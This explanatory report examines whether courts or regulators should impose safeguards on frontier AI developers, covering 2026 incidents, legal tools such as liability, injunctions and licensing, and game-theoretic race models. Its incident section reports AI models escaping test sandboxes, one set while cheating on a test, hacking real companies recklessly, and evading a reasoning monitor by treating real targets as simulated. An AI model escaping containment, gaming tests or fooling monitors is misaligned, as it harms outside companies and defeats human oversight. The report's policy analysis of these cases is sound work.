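# Should courts or regulators impose safeguards on frontier AI developers?

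## The question, the companies and the legal tools

Frontier AI developers are companies that train artificial intelligence models at or near the highest capability yet reached. In the United States they mostly set their own safety rules, deciding which dangers to test for, who may use a model and when to hold one back. That arrangement came under pressure in 2026. Models from four developers broke into outside companies' computer systems during tests, and states and nonprofit groups asked judges to restrict the training of new models. Members of Congress wrote several bills, but none had become law by early December. In a September poll, 64% of Americans said that AI was developing too fast, according to the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). President Donald Trump, who regards the industry as critical to global competition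 and the stock market, has resisted anything that might slow it.

### The companies and their safeguards

Only a small group of companies develops frontier AI. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 article by the Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan, lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, several of which work closely with cloud providers such as Amazon and Microsoft. (xAI has since become a unit of Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX, first called SpaceXAI and now SpaceXSI.) Together these firms are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on the next generation of systems.

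These companies build foundation models. A model is a complicated mathematical function that turns inputs into outputs. Until recently, the commercially important models were narrow, so one that steered a car could not also diagnose a disease. A foundation model learns from a large part of the text on the internet and can then serve as a chatbot, a programmer, a research assistant or an agent, which is a system that plans and carries out long tasks by itself. Its developer trains a baseline model, improves it with further training, often uses it inside the company, and may then release it, either as a service on computers the developer controls or as a file anyone can download. Legal safeguards might apply at any of these steps.

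A safeguard is any measure that lowers the chance or the size of harm from a model. Some are built into the model or placed around it. According to BTPM's *Why did OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models hack other companies?* (2026), the US government forced Anthropic to suspend the public release of its model Fable in June 2026, citing cybersecurity, and when the two sides reached an agreement two weeks later, Anthropic added a guardrail that makes the model reject some requests. Guardrails can hinder defenders as well as attackers. When OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and software, Hugging Face first asked Anthropic's models for help with its defence, but they refused and it used a Chinese model instead.

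Delay is also a safeguard. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, reported that in September 2026 OpenAI stopped training for a second time because its agents had again escaped a secure test environment. The pause was voluntary, and the company could decide when to resume.

### The incidents of 2026

The attack on Hugging Face turned out to be one of a series. Between July and September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google each acknowledged that its models had entered real companies' systems during tests of hacking ability. The models were supposed to stay inside sealed environments. OpenAI's models got out while trying to cheat on the test. In the other companies' cases, a set-up mistake had left an internet connection open. Anthropic counts four such incidents, not including one that a British government institute reported from its own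 testing. CTV News reported Meta's case in August. *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (The Irish Times, 2026) reports that Google's models entered the three companies' systems in May, and that Google told those companies but not the public, on the grounds that the models had done no damage.

Everyone in the dispute now argues from these events, but they interpret them differently. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a safety nonprofit, told the Los Angeles Times that competition had led companies to rush and cut corners on their test environments (*Another bot from a top AI company escapes and hacks multiple firms*, 2026). The investor Bill Gurley objected to developers who speak of their own models in the third person when the models misbehave. Anthropic first described its cases as closer to operational failures, but concluded after a longer study that the models had acted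 recklessly and disregarded evidence that their targets were real.

Both sides can draw on that study. Anthropic believes that proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents, that the models were running without the protections it ships to customers, and that such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told the model to mount a cyberattack. A sceptic of new law can reasonably call this a fixable engineering mistake. Supporters of new law can point out that Anthropic's checks before release had not shown that misbehaviour this severe was possible. Anthropic also found that a program it uses to monitor models' written reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness would have missed the worst case, because the model's reasoning led the program to treat the surroundings as simulated.

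### Whether, who and how strictly

People who draw lessons from the incidents often treat three questions as one. The first is whether anyone outside the companies needs the power to insist on safeguards. The second is whether a court, a legislature or a specialised agency should hold that power. The third is how far it should go, from requiring companies to publish test results to prohibiting them from building certain systems. People who agree on the need for constraint can still disagree about the other two.

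Supporting safeguards is also different from supporting laws that require them. In September, the parent companies or chief executives of the five developers and the chipmaker Nvidia signed an accord with Trump that commits them to internal and external audits. They are to hire an outside auditor by 31 December 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The accord is voluntary, and Trump has called it "self-policing". Those who want legislation accept audits but object that a company can abandon a voluntary one when it becomes inconvenient.

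The sharpest disagreement over whether courts or regulators should take the lead is between people who agree on the problem. Gabriel Weil's *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024) starts from an externality, in that developers create risks, some of them catastrophic, that fall on other people. Weil wants lawsuits to be the main way of controlling those risks, with regulation filling the gaps. Ramakrishnan, Matthew van der Merwe and Markus Anderljung also wanted the risks controlled, but thought that lawsuits should mostly serve as a stopgap until an agency could regulate.

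Leaving safeguards to the courts would not necessarily be milder than regulation, because strictness varies as much within each institution as between them. Florida has asked a judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. The Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division* describes a suit that asks a court to stop five developers from building more advanced models at all. The proposals before Congress include reporting rules and a permanent ban.

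A rule must also specify what it regulates. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), writing for the Carnegie Endowment, describe a long argument between those who would regulate the models themselves and those who would regulate only their use. The investment firm a16z takes the second view, as its policy head explained on The Cognitive Revolution's *a16z on Protecting Little Tech*. Ball and Ramakrishnan instead propose regulating large developers as companies.

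### The legal tools

Damages are money that a court orders a defendant to pay for harm. The injured person, or the family of someone who has died, sues after the harm occurs, but a developer that expects to pay has a reason to take care earlier. No new statute is needed, because tort law, the general law of civil wrongs, automatically covers new technologies. Ramakrishnan expects tort law to provide most of the governance of frontier AI until legislatures do more. The first suits over foundation models have already reached the courts.

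The rule of liability determines what an injured person must prove. Under negligence, the plaintiff must show that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the harm. Under strict liability, the developer pays for the harm it caused no matter how careful it was. A model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026), an advocacy group, would limit strict liability to catastrophes caused by the most powerful models. It defines a catastrophe as at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, a billion dollars of property damage or significant disruption of critical infrastructure, in one event or over twelve months. Courts can sometimes add punitive damages, a further sum meant to punish or deter. States can also sue for financial penalties, as eight have done against OpenAI.

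An injunction is a court order to do something or to stop doing it. A judge can grant one before anyone is hurt if the plaintiff persuades the judge that a legal wrong is under way or threatened, and can grant a preliminary injunction before the trial. This makes an injunction the tool a court could use to impose safeguards on a model still in training. A state attorney general may ask for one, and so may a private plaintiff with standing, which is a sufficient stake of its own in the case. The nonprofits base their request on California's law against unfair business practices and on public nuisance, which is an unreasonable interference with a right the public shares, such as health or safety.

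The remaining tools mostly need a legislature to create them and an agency or attorney general to enforce them. A disclosure duty obliges a developer to publish or report information. Before release, the developer may have to disclose a safety framework, which states which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. After an accident, it must file an incident report. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, New York's law sets a 72-hour deadline, while California's law and the European Union's code of practice vary the deadline with the severity of the incident. Google chose to keep its May incidents from the public, and a reporting law can remove that choice if it defines incidents broadly enough. Disclosure can also be limited to officials. In an August blueprint, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) proposes that the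 federal government see, in confidence, how far developers are automating their own research.

In an audit, an outsider checks what the developer has done against its own promises or a legal standard. Audits can take place at any stage and can be repeated. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill introduced in July by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, would let a new official in the Commerce Department license independent organisations to carry them out, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Because an audit does not by itself stop anything, the bill would also let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's development work in the face of an "imminent catastrophic risk", with civil or criminal penalties for a company that disobeyed. A legislature can also prescribe a safeguard directly. The AI Kill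 Switch Act, another House bill introduced in July, would require developers to keep a working means of shutting their systems down.

Licensing forbids developers from training a model above a certain size, releasing it, or both, until a regulator approves. The developer must convince the regulator that it should be allowed to start, whereas an injunction requires a plaintiff to convince a judge that the developer should stop. The United States has no licensing statute for frontier models, but it may have had something close to licensing in practice. In June 2026 the Trump administration restricted Anthropic's most capable models and asked OpenAI to hold back another model, which ARI called a de facto licensing scheme. Senators have discussed an arrangement in which the government could try to block the release of a model it considers unsafe and the developer could contest the decision before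 a federal judge, according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026).

A ban prohibits an activity and offers no route to approval. In domestic law, a legislature would have to enact it, and it would take effect before training begins. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence, which a summary of their bill defines partly as systems that "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities". Someone would have to turn those words into a test that developers could apply before starting a training run. Their plan also includes a moratorium, or temporary ban, that would stop advanced development until a federal regulator had written safety rules, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Rejects Calls for More AI Regulation, Calls Safety Concerns a ‘Hoax’*.

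### The main positions

Most participants in the dispute hold some version of one of these views.

- Binding rules now. Ramakrishnan defends negligence law as the best form of liability for AI, yet concludes that liability alone is inadequate. He calls a regime in which government or neutral experts make sure that developers investigate and reduce their risks "urgently required".
- Liability first. Weil would combine strict liability with compulsory insurance and punitive damages, and use regulation for the harms that lawsuits cannot reach. He was still calling liability the central pillar in February 2026, in a talk announced by Harvard College (2026).
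- Disclosure only. Ball (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025*, drafted a statute that relied on transparency and the common law, with a three-year national "learning period" in place of a patchwork of precautionary rules. He has since moved: by June 2026 he favoured government-certified auditors who would check each developer against its own safety framework, according to SmarterX.
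- A halt. Irreplaceable, a campaign group modelled on the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s, wants all frontier development to stop. Its director, Phil Aroneanu, says that a pause would give Congress the time to write good legislation.
- No AI-specific law. Trump says that the government already has "tremendous" criminal and regulatory power over the companies, though CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders* (2026) noted that it was unclear which powers he meant. The libertarian writer Adam Thierer would leave the matter largely to the market, on the account that Winter and Bullock, in *Radical Optionality*, give of his work.

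## How competition can weaken safety

The argument that developers will not restrain themselves usually starts from competition. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a company that delays a release for more testing risks losing market share to less cautious competitors. Waiting for better security carries the same risk, and the loss is large if the first good product attracts most of the customers and investment. A developer that skips the tests keeps whatever it gains, but if its model then helps somebody attack a hospital, the hospital and its patients bear most of the loss. The report adds that companies have little incentive to prevent harms that are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace.

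Even a monopolist would spend too little on protecting strangers. Competition adds a further problem, because a developer that does want to protect them falls behind its rivals by doing so, and may achieve little if a rival releases an untested model anyway.

### A two-firm example

Suppose two firms each have a model almost ready, and each must choose between testing it and shipping it early. If both test, each earns 5. If only one ships early, it earns 8, less 1 for the loss it expects to suffer itself if the model does harm, and the firm that tested earns 2. If both ship early they share the market as before, and each earns 5 less 1. One firm's earnings are therefore:

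| | Rival tests | Rival ships early |
|---|---|---|
| Firm tests | 5 | 2 |
| Firm ships early | 7 | 4 |

Whatever its rival does, a firm earns 2 more by shipping early than by testing. Both firms therefore ship early and earn 4 each, although each would earn 5 if both tested. This is a prisoner's dilemma. It can arise without reckless managers, and exchanging promises to test does not solve it, because each firm gains by breaking its promise.

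A penalty above 2 for shipping early makes testing the better choice. With a penalty of 3, a firm that ships early earns 4 if its rival tests and 1 if its rival does not, and it would do better by testing in both cases. Both firms then test, neither incurs the penalty, and each earns 5 instead of the 4 it would earn if both shipped early without a penalty. This is why a company might sincerely ask for a rule that binds it. The penalty could be a fine, a damages award or a lost licence, but the firm has to expect it. If the chance of getting caught is only 50%, the penalty must exceed 4.

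The table does not include the harm to outsiders, so the firms would make the same choice whether early release imposed an expected loss of 10 or 1,000 on the public. They would choose differently only if their own share of the loss rose from 1 to more than 3.

The result depends on the numbers. Suppose customers distrust untested models, so that a firm shipping early against a careful rival gets only 5.5, or 4.5 after its own expected loss. Testing is now the better reply to a rival that tests, but shipping early is still the better reply to a rival that ships early, because it yields 4 rather than 2. Each firm will test if it trusts the other to test, so a believable promise might be enough. Much of the disagreement over whether developers need a law is about which of these two games they are in.

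### Racing to the Precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the formal model on which later work builds. In the model, n teams race to build the first transformative AI. Each team draws a random capability x between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is x − s, so every precaution slows it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

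A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for "enmity". At e = 0 the team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. For companies, e is roughly the share of the prize that the losers miss. A second quantity, μ, measures how much skill matters compared with skipping precautions. If μ is 10, skill can change a team's score by up to 10, while dropping every precaution adds only 1, which is seldom worth the danger. If μ is close to 0, the teams are almost equal in skill and the least careful one wins.

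Suppose first that no team knows anybody's capability, including its own. All teams then choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e, so the expected gain is εse/μ. Against this, the team adds ε to the risk of disaster in the races it would have won anyway, at a cost of ε/n. It stops cutting when the gain equals the cost, which gives

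s = μ/(en),

or complete safety if μ is at least en. The chance of disaster is 1 − μ/(en).

If each team knows only its own capability x, it chooses a safety level of s = x/(en − e + 1), up to a maximum of 1. Less capable teams therefore take more risk. If all capabilities are public, safety depends on the gap Δ between the two most capable teams. The second team can overtake the leader only by setting its safety lower than the leader's by Δ, which is worthwhile as long as the leader's safety is above Δ/e. The leader therefore chooses a safety level of Δ/e, so the race becomes more dangerous as the gap narrows.

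With μ = 2, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | All teams know all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

Adding teams makes these races more dangerous, except when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal. In that case only weak teams take large risks, and a weak team seldom beats many others, so at μ = 10 and e = 1 the risk falls from 1.3% with two teams to 0.5% with five. The race is always safest when teams know nobody's capability, including their own. When enmity is at its maximum, the race is riskier if teams can see each other's capabilities than if they know only their own, but at low enmity and low μ the reverse can be true.

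The percentages are not forecasts. The model assumes one race, one winner and a fixed trade-off between safety and speed, whereas several companies now sell competing AI systems and none has taken the whole market. But teams in the model risk a disaster even though it would ruin the team that caused it. This makes the conclusion more troubling, because real developers would escape much of the damage from many accidents and so have less reason to prevent them.

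### Later models and an experiment

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) replaces the assumption that is easiest to attack, that the highest score always wins. In its model, two rivals have scores k₁ and k₂, and the first wins with probability exp(mk₁)/(exp(mk₁) + exp(mk₂)), where m is the race's decisiveness. With m = 1, a lead of 0.1 gives a 52% chance of winning, so a rival gains little by sacrificing safety for it. With m = 50, the same lead gives a 99% chance. Risk generally rises with m, and making capabilities public is more dangerous than keeping them private only when m is high. When m is lower, publicity tends to reduce risk, because rivals who learn that they are far apart compete less.

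Emery-Xu and colleagues wrote about states and military technology, and drew their examples from the Cold War. In 1957 the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States built quickly to catch up. By 1961 the United States had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Applying this work to companies assumes that they respond to a rival's lead as states do.

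*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide their resources between speed and safety. As more firms enter, each puts a larger share into speed. Above a certain number of firms, they keep racing even though reaching the goal has negative expected value for them. Dziuda explains, in an account by UChicago Harris (2026), that a catastrophe caused by someone else would also hit a firm that had stayed out of the race, so it "may as well participate" and hope to win. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) derives similar conditions by a different method and calls them the "suicide region".

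In the same model, taking computing power away from firms does not always reduce the danger, because when there are few competitors, richer firms may spend more on safety as well as on speed. The model also predicts that if one firm can credibly commit to going slower, its competitors will slow down too. In the two-firm table above, by contrast, a firm that tests alone loses.

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) worked out when to expect such a response. In their model, two firms advance their technology at the same speed until each decides to stop for good. A firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's, and the more advanced technology determines the risk of a disaster that would end both firms' profits. Each firm compares the percentage by which further progress would raise its profits with the chance that this progress would cause the disaster. A firm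 continues whatever its rival does while the risk is low, but once the risk is high enough, it prefers to stop if and only if its rival stops.

If both firms see each other's decisions immediately, they always stop racing by a definite point. A firm that stops there knows that its rival will notice and have no reason to go on alone. Otherwise, the outcome depends on how quickly and how well they can observe each other. When news of a halt travels slowly, both firms may race until disaster is certain. When it travels fairly fast, they eventually stop, but each would rather confirm that the other has stopped first. A firm also will not stop if it thinks its rival is probably the type that never stops.

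Information is a danger in Armstrong and colleagues' model but can help in Fudenberg and Koh's because the two models concern different information. In the first, teams learn how capable their rivals are before making a single choice, while in the second, a firm learns that its rival has stopped and can respond by stopping too. A disclosure law that revealed only how close the competitors were could make a race worse, while one that let each confirm the others' restraint could help end it. Fudenberg and Koh also show that competing firms never stop advancing the frontier earlier than a monopolist would. Their monopolist still accepts some risk for profit, so merging all the developers into one would not remove the externality.

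There is little evidence from human participants. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) analysed the choices of 338 people who played a race game in pairs. In each round, a player chose either Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. Unsafe choices also raised the player's own risk of a setback, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. The race lasted at least five rounds, and each further round had a one in five chance of being the last.

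Both of the hypotheses that the researchers had registered in advance failed. Players facing a 90% maximum risk did not choose Unsafe less often than those facing 60%, and players' general attitude to risk did not predict their choices. An exploratory analysis found something else. A player was more likely to choose Unsafe if the opponent had just done so, and that pattern held up across the statistical models. Players who were behind also chose Unsafe more, although the evidence for this was weaker and depended on which other factors the analysis included. (In a model of rival states, *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a laggard with little capability holds back from risky technology until it catches up.)

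These results fit the idea that carelessness spreads between competitors. But every participant was in a race, so the experiment cannot show that people without rivals would have been more careful. The players also risked only their own winnings, while the policy question is mostly about harm to other people.

### When competition does not weaken safety

Competition can also make products safer. A coding agent that deletes its customers' files will lose those customers, so its developer has a reason to fix it even without a regulator. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that because spending on safety is hard to separate from spending on product quality, fierce competition should lead to considerable investment in safety for many kinds of accident. This works best when the buyers are the ones harmed, can tell a reliable product from an unreliable one, and see failures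 often enough to learn from them. In the two-firm example, such buyers would lower the 8 that a firm earns by shipping early and raise the 2 that a careful firm earns against a careless rival. If there were enough of these buyers, both firms would test even without a penalty.

Rare catastrophes meet none of those conditions. The victims may never have bought anything from the developer, and there may be no earlier failures to judge it by. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* therefore argues that frontier developers neglect the forward-looking research needed to investigate catastrophic risks. Some safeguards against these risks also make the product worse for honest buyers. Refusals led Hugging Face to use a Chinese model, for example, and a developer watching its sales would notice customers leaving for that reason.

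Concern for reputation might offset some of the competitive pressure to cut back on safety. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) says a risky release could damage users' trust so badly that a company's long-term interest in safety outweighs the short-term pressure. It also notes a lack of direct studies of safety investment in the AI market, so the strength of this effect is not yet known.

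Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, believes that a careful company can also start a "race to the top". He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practices attracted them to Anthropic, and says that those companies then almost always become more interested in the practice. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the mechanism but doubts that the overall trade-off is worthwhile. Anthropic has to stay near the front to set the example, which encourages other developers to go faster, and in the blogger's view even the best current practice falls far short. The mechanism also works only for practices that recruits and customers can see and care about.

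### What the companies have done

Public promises are a fairly good test of the theory, since in a prisoner's dilemma, promising to stop alone should put a developer at a disadvantage. Anthropic used to have such a promise. Its 2025 policy required it to weaken or postpone a model that could substantially help someone with basic technical knowledge make a biological weapon, if the required protections were not ready. In February of that year, its safety staff feared that Claude 3.7 Sonnet might be that capable. According to Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), which relays reporting by Bloomberg, Amodei delayed the release although competitors were rushing to release their own models and he was closing an investment round that valued the company at more than $61 billion. After almost a week of tests, the staff concluded that the model was less capable than they had feared, and Anthropic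 released it.

A year later, in February 2026, Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. The organisers of a November statement calling the company unsafe count this among their reasons. The month before, an interviewer at the World Economic Forum had asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would favour a pause if every competitor paused too. Hassabis thought he would. Amodei agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement was "very hard" to get. In June Anthropic made a new pledge to slow down if every rival did the same. One would expect this sequence from firms that want to stop only if others do. It does not prove that competition caused the February change, since a company can also drop a promise it no longer thinks useful.

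The April 2025 version of OpenAI's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, allows the company to adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to first confirm that the risks had actually changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. These are serious conditions, but OpenAI itself decides whether it has met them. If several developers adopted such clauses, one careless release could lead all of them to loosen their safeguards.

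The leaders have asked for a slowdown that applies to every developer. In a September essay, Amodei called on the industry to give safety measures time to catch up and argued that even "an extra year or two" would greatly reduce the danger. Employees of the frontier companies had already published an open letter asking for the ability to pace development. OpenAI replied that the world might at some point need to slow the advance of AI, according to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that on 30 November OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how far a superintelligence could surpass humans.

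AI companies that call for common safety rules while they keep building may be marketing themselves. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues offer a less cynical explanation, in which a firm caught in a race supports common rules because they relieve the pressure to match its rivals. Companies would make the same public statements under either explanation, but the two differ on what a company would do alone, to its own disadvantage.

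OpenAI paused alone twice in 2026. The first pause, in August, stopped some of its training for two weeks. The second, from 20 September to 1 October, covered both training and evaluation of its most capable models. The company now runs frontier training without a live internet connection, according to *Managing frontier AI risk*, which it published in November. Such pauses would be unlikely in a strict prisoner's dilemma. But both were short, and they came in a summer when escaped models were in the news and a further escape might have set the company back by more than two weeks.

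Anthropic delayed training its next model without such a trigger. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) announced on 30 November that the company had moved the first stage of training from November to January, at the earliest, to improve security and alignment, meaning how reliably a model acts on human intentions. Amodei considers six weeks a substantial delay because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The company is also moving more than 100 additional employees to safety work (Mathur, *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*).

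Using their model, forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimate that Anthropic's delay of one large training run will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues. The estimate covers only timing, however, and six weeks spent protecting a model from theft could be worthwhile even if dangerous capabilities arrived no later.

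The company also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research that makes later models more capable. Lifland expects that keeping this promise throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research would delay full automation of that research by about two weeks. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, ran the same project's model and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. Amodei wants a law requiring all developers to wait 60 to 90 days. Gould and Bostock calculate that a 60-day wait would gain only about four months, because researchers would keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. These delays are all much shorter than the year or two that Amodei has said would make a great difference.

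Mythos, a model that Anthropic held back from February to June 2026, may be a better example of restraint that sets a developer back. Amodei wrote that the company had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". If that is right, a frontier developer can give up much of its lead and survive, which is evidence against the most extreme theoretical models of an AI race.

Outsiders have to take much of this on trust. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date, and that the company alone decides when its security is good enough to resume. The prospectus for Anthropic's stock market listing had already disclosed a delay of more than a month and warned investors that safety measures could slow the company's progress relative to competitors. Investors do not seem to have minded, as the shares rose 15.9%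 on the day of the essay, though index funds had to buy that day anyway. Fudenberg and Koh argue that a halt gives rivals no reason to halt too if they cannot observe it.

### Why they cannot simply agree

In the two-firm example, the obvious remedy is a contract in which both firms promise to test, but American antitrust law makes that risky. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and an agreement to hold back new models looks much like an agreement to limit output. Even a safety motive may not make the agreement legal. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, which the society had defended by arguing that price competition would lead to shoddy and dangerous work.

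On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that public support by the companies' leaders for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors, the Associated Press reported.

Since a 2007 Supreme Court decision, plaintiffs in such antitrust cases have had to allege facts that suggest an actual agreement, not just similar behaviour by competitors. Each of these leaders could have called for a slowdown for independent reasons, and antitrust law generally protects companies that jointly ask the government for legislation. But even a weak suit is expensive to defend, and a plaintiff who wins receives triple damages, so company lawyers have good reason to discourage the conversations that an agreement would require. Executives' public statements also carry other legal risks, and Florida is using some of Altman's in its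 case against OpenAI.

Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver for talks about safety. Altman thought safety work did not need to wait for one. They may have had different work in mind. The antitrust risk is fairly small when companies exchange test results or warnings about attacks, but much larger if they agree on when to train the next model, which an industry-wide slowdown would require.

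In November the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, published antitrust experts' views on the issue. Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. With guidance, developers would know which kinds of cooperation the government does not intend to challenge, but private plaintiffs such as the subscribers could still sue. Guidance also would not deal with a developer that refused to join an agreement, or one that joined and cheated. Nathan Lambert, who writes about AI models, argued on ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* that nobody can measure the frontier, which would make cheating hard to prove. A statute requiring every developer to test would face the same measurement problem, but the companies would not have to agree with each other, and a developer that stayed out of the talks would still have to obey it.

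## How liability for damage changes a developer's incentives

In the two-firm example, both firms would have tested if each had expected to bear more than 3 of the loss from an early release, instead of 1. Damages can have that effect without a regulator telling developers which tests to run. If a release has a 2% chance of causing $500 million of harm, a fully liable developer faces expected damages of $10 million. It has reason to spend up to $5 million to halve that chance, because doing so would halve its expected damages.

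In practice, a developer pays for only part of the damage, because many victims never collect. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) point out in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* that someone whose bank password is stolen with the help of an AI system may never learn that AI was involved. If victims recover only a fifth of their losses, the developer expects to pay $2 million instead of $10 million and will treat the risk as a fifth of its true size.

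### The Hand formula

The best-known account of the reasonable care that negligence law demands comes from Judge Learned Hand, who in 1947 decided a case about a barge that broke loose in New York Harbor with nobody aboard. On his formula, a defendant owes a precaution if

B < P × L,

where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of the accident without it, and L the size of the loss. Few precautions remove a risk completely, so it is more useful to compare the cost of each further step with the expected harm it prevents. Suppose the developer with the 2% risk can choose how much to test:

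| Testing | Cost | Chance of accident | Expected harm | Cost plus expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $10m | $10m |
| Standard | $3m | 1% | $5m | $8m |
| Extended | $7m | 0.5% | $2.5m | $9.5m |

Standard testing costs $3 million and prevents $5 million of expected harm, so the developer has a duty to do it. Extended testing costs another $4 million and prevents only $2.5 million more, so a developer that stops at standard testing has been careful enough.

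Under strict liability, the developer pays for its tests and for any accident, so its costs are the totals in the last column, which are lowest for standard testing. Under negligence, it pays $3 million if it does the standard tests and expects to pay $10 million if it does none. A rational developer therefore takes the same care under both rules, provided that the court sets the standard correctly and the developer can pay.

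Juries seldom make such calculations. California's standard instructions, which Ramakrishnan quotes, tell them to decide how a reasonably careful person would have acted. Courts also look to statutes, expert opinion and industry custom, and van der Merwe and colleagues note that falling short of industry practice is strong evidence of negligence. But only a handful of competing frontier developers set that practice. If competition leads them all to drop a safeguard, a developer without it will look less careless, although a court can still find a whole industry negligent.

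The two rules differ more over precautions that nobody has invented yet. Under strict liability, a developer would gain up to $5 million from a technique that removed the remaining 1% risk. Under negligence, a developer that already does the standard tests would gain nothing from it, because it does not pay for the remaining accidents. Weil considers this a major advantage of strict liability, since nobody yet knows how to make very capable AI systems reliably safe.

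### Whether to release at all

After standard testing, an expected harm of $5 million remains. The developer bears it under strict liability and the victims bear it under negligence, which can affect whether the developer releases the model. Suppose the release would earn $6 million before the $3 million cost of testing. The developer would make $3 million under negligence and release the model, but under strict liability it would expect to lose $2 million and would not release it.

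Which outcome is better depends on whether anyone else benefits. If no one does, the release costs $8 million in tests and expected harm but produces only $6 million in benefits, so strict liability rightly prevents it. But if the model also provides $4 million in benefits to people who don't pay for them, the total benefit of $10 million exceeds the cost, and preventing the release is a mistake.

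Ramakrishnan bases much of his defence of the negligence standard on these outside benefits. Under strict liability, a developer pays for all the harm it does to others but can charge for only part of the good, and the uncharged part may be large for a general-purpose technology. Weil would address this with grants, tax credits and prizes. In the example, a $4 million subsidy would lead the developer to go ahead with the release.

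Ramakrishnan objects that developers also decide how a model answers particular questions. A model that explains safe and unsafe doses of a common medicine will help many people and, occasionally, someone who intends self-harm. If the developer must pay for every such injury, it has reason to make the model refuse too often. A general grant does not change this, because the developer receives it whether or not the model answers. Only a subsidy for particular useful answers would help, and he doubts that any legislature would enact one. The objection is strong for everyday information but weaker for help with building a pathogen, where a refusal does most people little harm compared with the harm it might prevent.

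Weil makes his own objection to negligence in a July 2026 manuscript that Ramakrishnan discusses. He argues that courts ask whether the defendant should have taken some further precaution. If a model fails in a way that current science can neither predict nor prevent, there was no precaution to take, so the developer escapes liability even though it chose to run the risk.

Ramakrishnan thinks this misdescribes the law, because releasing a model despite a large unexplained risk can be careless. In 2014 Pennsylvania's supreme court accepted that a drug company can be negligent simply by selling a drug too harmful for anyone to use. An English judge wrote in 1951 that if people cannot play cricket on a ground without creating a substantial risk, they should not play there at all. Ramakrishnan also found no case in which an AI developer argued in its defence that its model's dangerous behaviour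 was impossible to prevent. The developers all argued that they had taken reasonable precautions.

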